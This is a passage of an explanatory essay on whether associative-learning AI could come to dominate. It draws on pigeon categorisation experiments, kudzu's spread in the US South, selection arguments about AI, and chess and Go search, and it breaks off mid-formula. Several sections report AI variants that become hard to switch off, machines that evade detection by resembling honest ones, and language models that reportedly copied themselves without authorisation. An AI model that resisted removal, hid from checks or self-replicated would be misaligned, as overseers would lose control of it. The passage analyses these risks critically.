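# Whether AI systems without human-like reasoning can dominate once they have resources and incentives

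## The claim, and what its terms mean

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems owe their abilities to training. To get a program to recognise a face or play a board game, engineers have it make an attempt, score the attempt, and adjust the program's internal numbers so that better attempts become more likely, rather than writing out rules for the task. Psychologists have studied a similar process in animals for more than a century. They call it associative learning, in which links between situations, actions and outcomes strengthen or weaken depending on what follows. This is how a dog learns to salivate at a bell and a rat learns to press a lever for food.

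Writers on AI disagree about whether a system that learns only by association could come to dominate human affairs. Some think it could, if people gave it enough computing power, money and opportunity. Others think it would also need a goal, or the ability to plan, or the ability to reason as people do. The disagreement matters because a common reason for not worrying about AI is that it doesn't really think, and that reason fails if the first view is right.

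### A blog post about pigeons and a vine

*The Bitter Lesson of Mental Kudzu*, a September 2025 post on a personal blog, states the first view bluntly. The blogger read a magazine article about pigeons and AI, worked out an outline with ChatGPT, and soon had an essay. The post contains no data and is not an authoritative source. It is useful because it lays out the whole argument plainly in a page or two, so a reader can see how each step depends on the one before.

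The blogger compares AI to a pigeon that forms habits from rewards and punishments, but with vastly more practice and a vastly bigger brain. People had expected something more like the velociraptors of *Jurassic Park*, cunning hunters that work out how to open doors. The blogger considers such a learner primitive, but argues that "once it's empowered by resources and incentives, it dominates," much as kudzu, a vine, has overrun parts of the American South without being smarter than anything it smothers. The blogger doesn't expect anyone to restrain AI, because those who could impose limits benefit from not doing so. Companies want markets, governments want an edge over other governments, and researchers want breakthroughs. They will have reason to hold back only when recklessness does them more harm than good, and by then it may be too late.

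The blogger uses two words in the central sentence, "incentives" and "dominates", in more than one sense. In the passages about pigeons, the incentive is the reward that shapes the learner's behaviour, the equivalent of a pellet of grain. In the passages about companies and armies, it is the profit or power that people expect from owning the learner. Only the second kind explains why anyone would give the learner more computers. The meaning of "dominates" also changes. The blogger's examples of AI spreading are modest (writing advertising copy, generating code, managing logistics), but a few paragraphs later AI has become a bait that drags the fisher into the water. A program can take over the writing of advertising copy without harming the people who use it.

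The title also has a problem. It uses a phrase Sutton coined in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on why general methods that exploit growing computing power keep beating methods built on human expertise. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) quotes Sutton as crediting "search and learning", but the blogger leaves out search, which in a chess program means looking ahead through possible moves.

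### The article behind the post

In *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, the science writer Crair (2025) describes in *MIT Technology Review* how computer science took up a discarded school of psychology. In 1943 the American psychologist B.F. Skinner tried to make bombs more accurate by having birds steer them. After crows proved too hard to manage, he trained pigeons by giving them food for pecking at the right target on aerial photographs. He planned to strap them into the nose of a warhead, where they would guide it by pecking at a live image of the target. The military never used them, but Skinner came away convinced that the pigeon was an ideal laboratory animal and that association was the building block of all behaviour, including human behaviour.

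Psychologists turned against Skinner from the late 1950s on, after the linguist Noam Chomsky harshly criticized his book on language. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology as an undergraduate, went back to the old animal experiments anyway. He and Andrew Barto began working together on AI in the late 1970s and developed what they called reinforcement learning, in which a program is trained by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The program had to try actions and remember which ones had earned a reward in which situation. "It's basically instrumental learning," Sutton told Crair, using the psychologists' term for what Skinner's birds did. Sutton and Barto won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for this work.

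Crair is much more cautious about dominance than the blogger he inspired, who alone goes from "learns surprisingly well" to "dominates". Crair mentions dominance once, saying that *if* AI is close to escaping its creators' control, the new overlords may resemble pigeons more than people, but he does not argue that it is close. He also reports that Sutton thinks animals build models of the world from experience and use them to plan, which does not fit well with using the pigeon as a symbol of thoughtless pecking.

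### What a pigeon can learn, and how

The evidence for "learns surprisingly well" is good. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland showed pigeons a large set of photographs and rewarded them with food for pecking at those that included a person. The birds were given no definition of a person. They pecked at random at first, then improved. They also went on to sort photographs they had never seen, so memory of which pictures had earned food can't fully explain their success. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) treats this result as the founding discovery of the field.

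How would that work without a definition? Pusch and colleagues describe a model in which the bird's visual system breaks each picture into features, and learning adjusts the link between each feature and the peck in proportion to the reward-prediction error, the gap between the reward the bird got and the reward it expected. The simplest version of such a rule fits on one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

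V is the reward the learner currently expects from an action in a given situation, and r is the reward it actually receives. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap between r and V that each trial closes. Suppose α is 0.1, a correct peck always earns a reward of 1, and the bird starts with V at 0. After the first peck, V is 0.1. On the second peck the gap is 0.9, so V rises by a tenth of that, 0.09, to 0.19. V reaches 0.65 after ten trials and 0.88 after twenty. The increases get smaller because the gap does, and once the bird fully expects the grain, receiving it no longer changes V.

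Applying the rule to separate features of the photographs produces categories. Suppose half the pictures contain a person. A patch of sky that appears equally often with and without people will precede food about half the time, so its value stays around 0.5 and doesn't help the bird predict food. The shape of a human head precedes food nearly every time, so its value climbs towards 1 and the bird ends up pecking at pictures of people.

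The rule also lowers V gradually when rewards stop. If the experimenter stops rewarding pecks, r is 0 and each peck reduces V by a tenth of its current value. Starting from 0.88, it takes six unrewarded pecks to bring V below 0.5. The learner cannot conclude that the arrangement has changed, so V falls only through repeated unrewarded pecks.

Edward Wasserman, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has spent much of his career studying the limits of associative learning. He and two co-authors designed a task to defeat anyone who looks for a rule. Pigeons had to sort discs filled with parallel black lines, which varied in width and tilt. Every possible disc can be plotted as a point on a map, with line width running across and tilt running up. The experimenters drew two rings on this map, one inside the other, cut each ring into four pieces, and divided the eight pieces between two categories.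 No rule like "thick lines go left" will sort these discs. The pigeons succeeded, which *Resolving the associative learning paradox by category learning in pigeons* (Wasserman, Kain and O'Donoghue, 2023) took as a sign of how powerful and flexible association is. Crair reports that several undergraduates failed the same task. Most of the students eventually succeeded, but only after they had given up looking for a rule, and they could not easily explain afterwards what they had learned.

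Later that year, Turner and Wasserman (2023), in *The pigeon as a machine*, asked whether one very simple program could reproduce the records from four such tasks. The Guardian's account of the study, which Slashdot reposted as *Pigeons Problem-Solve Similarly To Artificial Intelligence, Research Shows*, says that there were 24 birds and that some tasks took them days and others weeks. The pigeons went from about 55% correct to 95% on one of the easier tasks, and from about 55% to 68% on a harder one. Guessing between two buttons gives 50%, so the birds did learn the harder task, but they still got nearly one disc in three wrong.

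The program has two adjustable parameters. Each disc activates the part of the map around its point, and the program strengthens or weakens the links from that region to the two buttons by error correction, much as in the rule above. What it learns from one disc therefore also affects its response to discs at neighbouring points. No part of the program singles out line width as the relevant feature or contains an explicit rule.

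In the most telling of the four tasks, Turner and Wasserman's pigeons learned one boundary on the map, to 85% accuracy on both categories, and then the experimenters moved it. Some discs kept their old category, some came from parts of the map the birds had never seen, and some now belonged to the opposite category. The pigeons stayed accurate on the first group, started at chance on the second, and did far worse than chance on the third, improving only gradually. An animal that grasped the new rule should have improved on all three together. The results instead fit an animal unlearning old values one error at a time, and the program showed the same pattern.

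A second result also suggests association. After birds had learned to tell an inner ring from an outer one, they did better on discs just inside the inner ring and just beyond the outer one than on the discs they had practised with. Psychologists call this peak shift and regard it as characteristic of association. The unfamiliar discs are further from the other category, so the birds are less drawn to the wrong button.

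Still, a program that fits the data shows only that association would be enough, not that a pigeon has nothing else. Turner and Wasserman tried only one associative model, did not test it against a more elaborate rival, and accept that other experiments might bring out more sophisticated strategies.

### What the pigeon misses

A different laboratory gave pigeons a task that a simple rule *would* solve. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, review a set of these experiments, which used the same kind of striped disc. In one version, the boundary on the map is vertical, so the learner can ignore tilt and sort by line width alone. In the other, the boundary is diagonal, so the learner has to combine both features. The second map is the first one turned by 45 degrees, so the two are equally hard for any learner that takes each disc as a whole. Only a learner that can isolate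 one feature and try out a rule on it should find the first version easier.

Humans find the version with a rule much easier, and so do macaques. In the first 600 trials of whichever task came second, the monkeys were 90% correct on the version with a rule and 67% correct on the version without. Eight pigeons learned the version with a rule and eight learned the version without, and the two groups did not differ in speed or final accuracy.

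Pigeons can still learn which features of a picture matter. *Focused and distributed* (Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman, 2026) describes earlier experiments that recorded where on a touchscreen the birds pecked. As the birds became more accurate, they pecked more at the features that predicted the category and less at those that predicted nothing. In another experiment, where the other features also carried some information, the birds spread their attention across the features even though one predicted the category perfectly. Pigeons can even learn something that looks like an abstract rule, though far more slowly than crows. Pusch and colleagues cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to report whether two pictures were the same or different. They could do this with new pictures only after lengthy training on a large set, and birds trained on a much smaller set could not.

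So association can achieve a lot, but it needs many trials. Whether that matters depends on how many trials the learner can run. A bird is limited by its lifespan and appetite, while a company with a warehouse of processors can run millions of trials. This part of the blogger's argument deserves to be taken seriously.

### From single pecks to long sequences

All of these experiments end in a peck at a button, and domination would take more than a single action. The obvious doubt is whether association can produce long, organised sequences of behaviour.

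It can, as Skinner showed by teaching rats to manipulate marbles and pigeons to play simple tunes on a four-key piano. Johan Lind, a biologist at Stockholm University, has worked out how far the mechanism might extend. As Crair explains it, an action that reliably leads to a reward takes on some of that reward's value, and can then serve as a reward for whatever came before it. Suppose that pressing a lever lights a lamp, and pecking the lit lamp delivers grain. By the rule above, twenty rewarded pecks bring the value of pecking the lamp to 0.88. If the lamp keeps its value, we can substitute 0.88 for r, and twenty presses bring the lever to 0.77, although the lever itself has never delivered any food. A third action that leads to the lever would reach 0.68 after another twenty tries. The bird learns the sequence backwards from the grain, one action at a time, and doesn't have to picture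 the grain when it begins the sequence.

Lind has built models in which social learning and tool use arise like this, and he suspects that the famous cases of planning and self-control in chimpanzees and ravens are habits learned through experience. He complains of an "associative learning paradox", in which biologists dismiss association as too crude to explain clever animals while people applaud it for producing humanlike behaviour in computers. Other psychologists have begun to use his argument. After one team reported that crows perform true statistical inference, another showed that a simple reinforcement-learning model could account for the birds' choices.

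Lind's models show that association could have produced these behaviours, but not whether it did. He doesn't extend this account to humans, because he thinks symbolic language and accumulated culture put them in a category of their own. The mechanism is also limited, because a learner adds a step to the chain only after it has stumbled on that step and something of value has followed. It can't learn a sequence that brings a reward only at the end if no one has ever happened to take the early steps in the right order, however valuable the sequence would be.

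### Goals, plans and reasons

That limit separates the learner in the rule from one that plans. A *model-free* learner stores how much reward each action has brought, which for the lever is a single number, and does not predict what its actions will cause. *Planning* means choosing an action by comparing the predicted consequences of several possible courses, which requires some representation of what leads to what. Suppose a pigeon gets its grain by pecking a red button, then watches through a window as someone moves the supply to a blue one. A planner that had understood the scene would go to the blue button on its next turn, while a model-free learner would keep pecking red until enough unrewarded pecks had lowered its number for that button. Planning in this sense requires neither language nor consciousness, so a program that compares the likely results of two chess moves is planning.

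A *goal* is an outcome that a system keeps steering towards, changing its means when circumstances change. A goal differs from the reward used in reinforcement learning. The trainer gives the reward, and the learner may end up with only a set of habits that used to earn it. A thermostat is a borderline case. It brings a room back to 20 degrees, but it can only switch the boiler on or off, and if the boiler breaks it will go on sending it the same signal. It would have a goal in this sense if it then turned on an electric heater or shut the windows.

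*Reasoning* means reaching conclusions by steps that also work on unfamiliar problems. Sorting a new photograph by its resemblance to old ones doesn't qualify, because the method fails when the new photograph doesn't resemble them. The pigeons that learned "same or different" are harder to classify, because two new pictures may look unlike anything the birds have practised with.

Crair writes that a computer trained by reinforcement needs no reasoning to form its associations and maximise its rewards. That is true of the training method, but the resulting system may still be able to reason, just as evolution, which does not reason, produced people who can.

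### Three things that "dominate" can mean

The weakest sense of dominance is *outperforming*, which means doing a task better than rivals. A calculator outperforms every accountant at long division. *Displacement* is stronger and means taking over most of a market, habitat or activity, as cars did when they replaced horses on the roads. The strongest sense is *lasting control*, which means deciding what happens to people in a way they cannot reverse. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. Cars displaced horses, for example, but drivers still control cars.

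In his best-known experiments, Wasserman trained pigeons, whose brains weigh about two and a half grams, to spot cancerous tissue and signs of heart disease in medical images. According to Crair, they did it as accurately as experienced doctors. Pigeons have not displaced pathologists or gained power over them, so even expert ability at a task does not settle whether a system can dominate.

The blogger answers that nobody empowered the pigeons. Nobody built a planet-sized one, and no investor stood to get rich from it. This is a fair reply that preserves the claim but changes what it is about. If the same kind of learning leads to dominance for AI systems but left pigeons in a cage in Iowa, the difference must be due mostly to whoever hands out the resources rather than to the learner.

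The blogger does offer one route that bypasses human choice, which is Darwinian *selection*. This is the process by which variants that copy or spread faster become more common, whether or not anything intends it. A vine can cover a hillside without any intention, and a program that firms keep copying because it makes money will become common even if nobody decided that it should be everywhere. But the program's copying depends on people who pay for it.

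Opponents of the claim make three separate objections, and each could be right while the others are wrong:

- Dominance needs a goal, because a system with no outcome to steer towards has no reason to keep hold of anything once people stop pushing it along (Sutton himself denies that language models, the programs behind chatbots, have goals).
- Dominance needs planning, because keeping power from people who want it back means anticipating what they will do, and a table of past payoffs contains no forecasts.
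- Dominance needs reasoning, because running a society throws up problems without precedent, and association works best close to what the learner has already met.

All three count most against lasting control and least against outperforming, where the pigeons have already done well without showing any of the three. An argument about takeover by planning machines is therefore little help in judging whether simpler ones could crowd people out of a market.

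To explain a case of apparent dominance, it helps to ask who set the aim, who supplied the resources and who could withdraw them. Laboratory pigeons controlled none of these. Castro and colleagues kept their birds at 85% of their free-feeding weight so that they would work for a 45-milligram pellet. The experimenters chose the categories, a computer released the food, and either could stop at any time. Skinner's wartime birds were in the same position. He picked their targets and bought their grain, and their precise pecking made no difference once the military decided against using them.

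## Kudzu: how a plant without a mind takes ground

Kudzu suits the blogger's argument better than the pigeon does, because it isn't kept in a cage. It is a climbing vine of the pea family, native to Asia, and it has no brain, so it can't learn even by association. The vine's history and the surveys of its extent support a much smaller claim than its American nickname, "the vine that ate the South". If the nickname were literally true, kudzu would prove that a living thing can take over a region with no goal, plan or reasoning.

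### Who planted it

Japanese exhibitors brought kudzu to the Philadelphia Centennial Exposition in 1876 and to New Orleans in the 1880s. Southerners grew it for shade and called it the porch vine. A Florida farmer, C. E. Pleas, noticed that his livestock liked eating it and began selling rootstock by mail. *Cultivating Kudzu* (Stewart, 1997) estimates that by 1934, nearly sixty years after the plant arrived, farmers had planted about 10,000 acres (16 square miles), mostly for animal feed.

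The next year the federal government began promoting kudzu. A century of cotton had stripped the soil of Georgia and its neighbours, and the new Soil Conservation Service wanted a plant that would hold what was left. Its nurseries raised 2 million kudzu seedlings in 1935, 40 million in 1941, and about 100 million in all between 1935 and 1942. Many farmers distrusted the vine, so the government paid them up to $8 an acre to plant it. Railroads and highway departments planted it on bare embankments. Channing Cope, an Atlanta newspaper columnist with a morning radio show, founded a Kudzu Club whose 20,000 members scouted the countryside for places to plant more.

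Kudzu was harder to grow than its reputation suggests. It sets few seeds, and few of those germinate. The Service got its seed from Japan until late 1941. Its workers scratched the waterproof seed coats to let moisture in, then irrigated the beds and weeded by hand, because the seedlings were tender and recovered very slowly if stunted. By 1945 the South had about half a million acres of planted kudzu, up from 10,000 eleven years earlier. This growth, about 43% a year, came from people planting seedlings.

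Farmers had never found a way to make money from kudzu. When the payments stopped, they soon grazed or ploughed much of it away, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of Kudzu*. The Department of Agriculture dropped kudzu from its approved cover crops in the 1950s and, as Stewart notes, classed it as a weed in 1970.

The Soil Conservation Service set the aim, supplied the seedlings and the money, and could withdraw both. Withdrawing them was enough to control kudzu in the fields, where farmers had animals, ploughs and other uses for the land. It was not enough on road cuts and railway banks, where nobody grazed animals and the vine rooted wherever it touched the ground. By the 1950s, foresters and highway engineers were complaining of growth of 60 to 100 feet in a season. The government could stop planting kudzu by no longer paying for it, but removing an established stand takes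 repeated doses of herbicide. The root tuber, which can weigh 300 pounds according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Kudzu*, survives when the plant loses its leaves.

### How much ground it holds

Writers disagree about nearly every number in this story. Their seedling counts are fairly close: Stewart gives a hundred million, the Encyclopedia of Alabama more than 85 million, and Smithsonian magazine more than 70 million. Their figures for the area planted by the mid-1940s differ more, at half a million acres, three million acres and a little over one million acres respectively. The three-million figure looks doubtful, because 85 million seedlings spread over that area come to 28 an acre, or one for every 1,500 square feet, which seems thin for a plant that farmers were counting on to hold gullies together. It could still be right, though, because another federal agency, the Civilian Conservation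 Corps, planted additional kudzu.

Estimates of how much land kudzu covers today differ more widely. The Encyclopedia of Alabama gives more than seven million acres. UF/IFAS's *Pueraria montana var. lobata*, a University of Florida plant profile, gives two million acres of southern forest. The US Forest Service's survey found about 227,000 acres of forest with any kudzu in it, roughly a tenth of one percent of the South's forest. The same survey found 3.2 million acres of Asian privet, a shrub that doesn't feature in Southern folklore. The widely quoted figure of nine million acres of kudzu seems to have come from a small garden club publication, according to Smithsonian magazine.

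The survey is more trustworthy than the garden club, but its estimates for uncommon plants fluctuate. Miller, Lemke and Coulston describe the method in *The Invasion of Southern Forests by Nonnative Plants*. Surveyors visit permanent plots on a grid with points about three miles apart and record how much of each plot an invasive plant covers. Each subplot measures a twenty-fourth of an acre but represents about 1,500 acres of forest, so a few subplots can change the estimate substantially. According to UGA Extension, a university advisory service, Georgia's estimated kudzu cover rose from nearly 27,000 acres in 2009 to over 42,000 in 2011, then fell to just under 31,000 in 2017. Ten more fully covered subplots would be enough to produce the increase from 2009 to 2011.

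Noise on that scale can't explain the gap between 227,000 acres and seven million. Some of the gap arises because the survey covers only forest. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Kudzu* reports an expert estimate of another 500,000 acres in cities and suburbs, but the two figures together are still only about a tenth of seven million.

Many sources also repeat that kudzu gains 150,000 acres a year, while the Forest Service expects no more than 2,500. Miller and colleagues estimate that all the invasive plants in southern forests, some 300 species, together gain 145,000 acres a year. The similarity to the larger kudzu figure may be a coincidence.

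An extra 2,500 acres a year is about 1% of the surveyed area. So kudzu expanded by about 43% a year while a government paid people to plant it, and expands by about 1% a year in forests now that no government does. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts planted land and the second is probably a long-run average. Miller and colleagues calculate spread by fitting a straight line from a plant's introduction or main planting campaign to its present extent. Even so, differences in measurement are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

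Several things hold the vine back. Cattle and horses graze it down to stubs, which it can't survive for long. It climbs well in the sun at the edge of a wood but suffers in shade, so it often stops a short way behind the green wall that drivers see from the road. Landowners use goats and herbicide against it. Since about 2009, the Japanese kudzu bug, which apparently arrived in Atlanta by plane, has also fed on its sap. At one site that Smithsonian magazine mentions, the mass of kudzu fell by a third in less than two years.

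Kudzu outperforms and displaces its rivals on sunny embankments, but it has displaced very little across the South as a whole. The blogger's central example of mindless dominance is therefore dominant in the middle sense of the word only in patches, mostly on unwanted land where people planted it.

### Why some introduced plants spread

Most introduced species never become famous weeds. Miller and colleagues count about 20,000 non-native plant species living in the United States, of which about 4,500, more than a fifth, have "invasive tendencies", a loose standard. A 1993 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, which Stewart cites, used a stricter one. Of some 4,500 foreign plants and animals that had settled in the country, it listed only 79, under 2%, as regularly causing serious trouble, including kudzu. Neither count includes species that arrived and died out.

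Whether an introduced plant becomes invasive depends partly on its traits. Kudzu grows fast, takes nitrogen from the air like other legumes, and sends its roots deep enough to survive drought. But it has these traits in Japan too, where people have cultivated it for centuries, so they can't fully explain its spread elsewhere. Biologists also look at where a plant arrives and how it got there.

A species that crosses an ocean usually leaves behind the insects and diseases that attack it, which ecologists call enemy release. A plant can then put more into growth because less of it is eaten. The kudzu bug's effect on the vine is what enemy release predicts when an old enemy arrives. Disturbed ground also helps, because roads, felling and building break up established plant cover and let in light. Miller and colleagues list forest disturbance and fragmentation among the forces speeding up invasion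 in the South.

The remaining factor is repetition. Drought or grazing cattle may kill one batch of seedlings. But nurseries sent out a hundred million seedlings to five or more states over eight years, so many that some would land in the right place. UGA Extension notes that many of the kudzu plantings failed, but the government could afford those failures.

None of this requires intelligence, which supports the blogger's argument. Something mindless can take over an area if it has no enemies there and people keep adding more of it. But the vine depends on these conditions and can't create them itself.

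### Selection that nobody intends

A vine covering a bank involves only growth, while the more ambitious argument about AI concerns selection among variants. The best-known version of that argument is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which refers to genes or living things.

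1. *Variation*: individuals differ from one another. AI agents already do, because firms adapt them to different jobs and give them different limits.
2. *Inheritance*, or "retention" in Hendrycks's term: each generation resembles the one before. Developers modify existing systems, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse designs and data that worked.
3. *Differential spread*: some variants multiply faster than others. People copy and imitate the systems that serve them best, or seem to.

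From this, Hendrycks argues that the winners will tend to be selfish, in the sense that they behave in ways that increase their own numbers at others' expense. They don't have to intend this. Suppose a company runs two systems, one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in daily operations that switching it off would stop the business. When budgets tighten, the company will drop the first and keep the second. If this happens across thousands of companies, the systems still running will be the ones that are hard to remove, even if no engineer wanted that and no system was trying to survive. Likewise, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", and will sometimes earn more for its owner.

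A rare variant can become the majority if it grows faster than the rest. Suppose 1% of all AI agents belong to a variant that doubles in number every year, while the other 99% grow by 40% a year. The ratio of the variant to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 2/1.4, or about 1.43, each year. It must grow 99-fold for the two groups to be equal. It grows about 72-fold in twelve years and 103-fold in thirteen, so the variant overtakes the rest in the thirteenth year, even though the rest have grown 79-fold by the end of that year. The variant has under 6% of the total after five years, when it would be easy to ignore, 26% after ten, and 93% after twenty.

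The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that both rates hold for thirteen years, during which the total number of agents grows 160-fold and someone supplies the computers to run them. Kudzu shows why such extrapolation is risky. If it had kept spreading at 43% a year from 1945, it would have covered all 200 million acres of southern forest by 1962.

Hendrycks also leaves open who does the selecting. One of his examples is the web browser. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer many advantages, including sites that worked in no other browser, but people abandoned it once it became slow and insecure. This is differential spread, but it happened entirely through users' choices, and it removed a product that no longer served them.

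The economist Tyler Cowen made a more basic complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without one.

### An economy of machines that copy themselves

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which machines use a fixed supply of electricity to produce both consumer goods and more machines. Each machine wears out after one round of production. Its software is a single number, h, which sets how many copies of itself it makes before it starts making things for people. The best value for people is 1, because each machine then replaces itself and the rest of its output goes to consumers. Ely and Szentes ask whether market prices would stop machines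 with a slightly higher h from spreading if a copying error created a few of them.

If buyers can read a machine's software perfectly, prices can stop the spread of greedy machines, which make more copies of themselves from the same electricity. The market can value greedy machines at nothing, so a firm that runs one is using electricity to make worthless copies. The firm cuts the power, the machine makes at most one copy of itself, and the variant doesn't spread. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, greedy machines sell for the same price and receive the same electricity as the rest, so they make more copies and spread. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. An outcome is stable here if no small batch of altered machines can outgrow the machines already in use.

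Real buyers are somewhere in between, with some evidence about how a machine performs but not a complete understanding of it. Ely and Szentes represent this as a reading of how many copies the machine made, plus a random error that never exceeds some limit a. An honest machine's reading can't go above 1 + a, so anything higher gives a greedy one away. Even if buyers scrap every copy that comes with such a reading, the average number of surviving copies per greedy machine is

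h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. If the product is above 1, the variant spreads.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer towards it. A machine that makes 1.05 copies on average is detected one time in eight, so 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 copies survive and the variant dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected only one time in 200, so 1.005 copies survive and the variant spreads. Halving the excess halves the variant's advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so a variant with a small enough excess can always spread. Ely and Szentes prove that this holds for any imperfect readings, however precise, and that the only stable outcome is again the one with no human consumption.

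These machines have no plans or goals, and people in the model can unplug them. But the machines still take over the whole economy, because each firm decides separately how much power to buy and can't see which machines it should cut off. This result is the best theoretical support for the blogger's claim, and it goes well beyond anything kudzu has done.

How well the theorem applies to real economies depends on assumptions that are easy to question. Nobody in the model can rewrite the software or ban a type of machine, and the software is copied from machine to machine. Software companies normally install programs from a stored original, so an error in one installed copy doesn't spread. Hendrycks would answer that inheritance also runs from one version to the next, where nobody has a clean original of what they meant to build. The theorem also doesn't cover how fast variants spread. If the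 readings in the example were ten times more precise, the variant that makes 1.01 copies would die out. One that makes 1.0001 copies would still survive, but it could take about 14,000 generations to double its share. Better monitoring doesn't save the people in the model, but it could give them a very long time to find another solution.

### Spreading without buyers

People run AI systems because they expect something in return, much as farmers planted kudzu for $8 an acre. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich therefore compare the evolution of AI to domestication. Dog breeding is also a form of selection, but the breeder decides which animals reproduce and can favour docile ones. On this view, even a ruthless market may produce obedient machines if customers want obedience. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems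 could be a grave danger if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

However, breeders can select only for traits they can observe, such as whether a dog bites. Hendrycks observes that products can be adopted for seeming useful as well as for being useful, and Ely and Szentes's greedy machines survive by looking almost exactly like honest ones. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish, much as Boudry does, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) they argue that breeding can go wrong too, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss a rare and catastrophic failure. The New England Skeptical Society (2026) adds that nobody has yet bred an animal more intelligent than people.

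Kudzu became independent of its planters because sunlight and rain are free. A program needs a processor and electricity, which have owners. To spread without depending on buyers, it would have to run on computers without their owners' consent or earn enough to rent its own. It would also have to copy itself without a person asking, and the copies would have to pass on their differences for selection to occur. Finally, the copies would have to survive people's attempts to delete them. Replicators can be hard to eradicate, and smallpox is still the only human disease that people have eradicated. Attempts at deletion could also make matters worse because, as Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the replicators best at evading destruction are the ones that go on to reproduce.

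Boudry thinks this is still some way off and that Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already replicated themselves in experiments without explicit prompting, and that language models have copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether a program can copy itself unasked, but they don't establish that a line of such copies could keep getting the processors and electricity it needs for long enough to evolve.

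A different objection applies to both camps. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, argues that comparisons between AI and living things are misleading, because natural selection shaped every animal brain to serve reproduction, while engineers built AI for other purposes. This is a good reason not to assume that today's systems have an urge to multiply. The objection is weaker against Hendrycks, because kudzu spreads without such an urge and his argument requires only that some variants spread faster than others.

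A system could also fall between the feral program and the obedient one. It could still depend on buyers who could no longer practically refuse it, because their business didn't work without it. Kudzu never had that protection, since farmers were free to plough it up when the government stopped paying.

The argument about timing is hard to settle because the two sides have no agreed measurement. Müller and colleagues warn in the title of their reply against leaving the threat to intuition, yet they argue for urgency partly on the grounds that their own "intuition" and Hendrycks's converge. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a repeatable test of when a deployed system can evolve well enough to justify controls on its copying.

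## Chess and Go programs: winning with and without looking ahead

Unlike kudzu, which competes with plants that can't anticipate it, a chess or Go player faces an opponent who tries to spoil every plan. The obvious way to beat such an opponent is to look further ahead, so if outperforming everyone ever requires planning, it should in these games. Programs have played both games better than any human for years. Researchers have measured how well some of them play with their search switched off, and have looked inside others for signs of planning.

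### Half of the bitter lesson

In Sutton's history of computer chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. It worked through huge numbers of possible continuations and compared where they led, and learning played little part. Go took another twenty years, and the programs that finally mastered it combined search with a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, which they learned by playing against themselves. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep producing gains however much computing power people give them. *The Bitter Lesson of Mental Kudzu* credits progress in AI to the pigeon's way of learning and takes Sutton's essay to mean that intelligence at scale comes from "low-level association", although the chess program in his account relied mainly on search.

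The blogger is half right. Sutton does credit crude general methods, but one of them is search, which in these games is planning. The 1997 chess program was almost the opposite of a pigeon, since it looked far ahead and had learned almost nothing.

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes two readings of the "bitter lesson" essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is enough on its own, while the "soft" reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Chess and Go fit the soft reading well, but neither reading implies that the winning methods work by association.

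### How AlphaGo Zero combines learning and search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, uses both methods in a way that shows what each contributes. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) describes the program. Its learned part is a neural network that produces two outputs for any position. One is a probability for each possible move, which is roughly a first impression of what is worth playing, and the other is an estimate of who will win.

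The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move in the tree, the program stores three numbers: P, the probability the network assigns to the move; N, the number of times the search has followed it; and Q, the average value of the positions the search has reached through it. The program then repeats three steps.

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the move with the highest Q + U, where U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). It goes on like this, choosing for each side in turn, until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree.
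2. The network evaluates that new position, which supplies a value and a probability for each move that could come next.
3. The program adds 1 to N for every move on the path and works the new value into each Q.

The bonus directs early passes towards moves to which the network gives a high probability, then shrinks as the search revisits them. Suppose values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, untried moves start with a Q of 0, and U is exactly P/(1 + N). The network gives a tempting capture a probability of 0.6 and a quiet defensive move 0.2, so the first pass follows the capture. After nine passes through the capture, the search has found a strong reply, and the capture's average value has dropped to 0.1. Its bonus is now 0.06, for a total of 0.16. The quiet move's total is still 0.2, so the next pass follows that move. The search can therefore override the network's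 initial ranking before the program plays a move. In self-play the program made 1,600 such passes per move, in about 0.4 seconds, and favoured the moves it had followed most often.

The network learns from the search. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself, and after each batch of games the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

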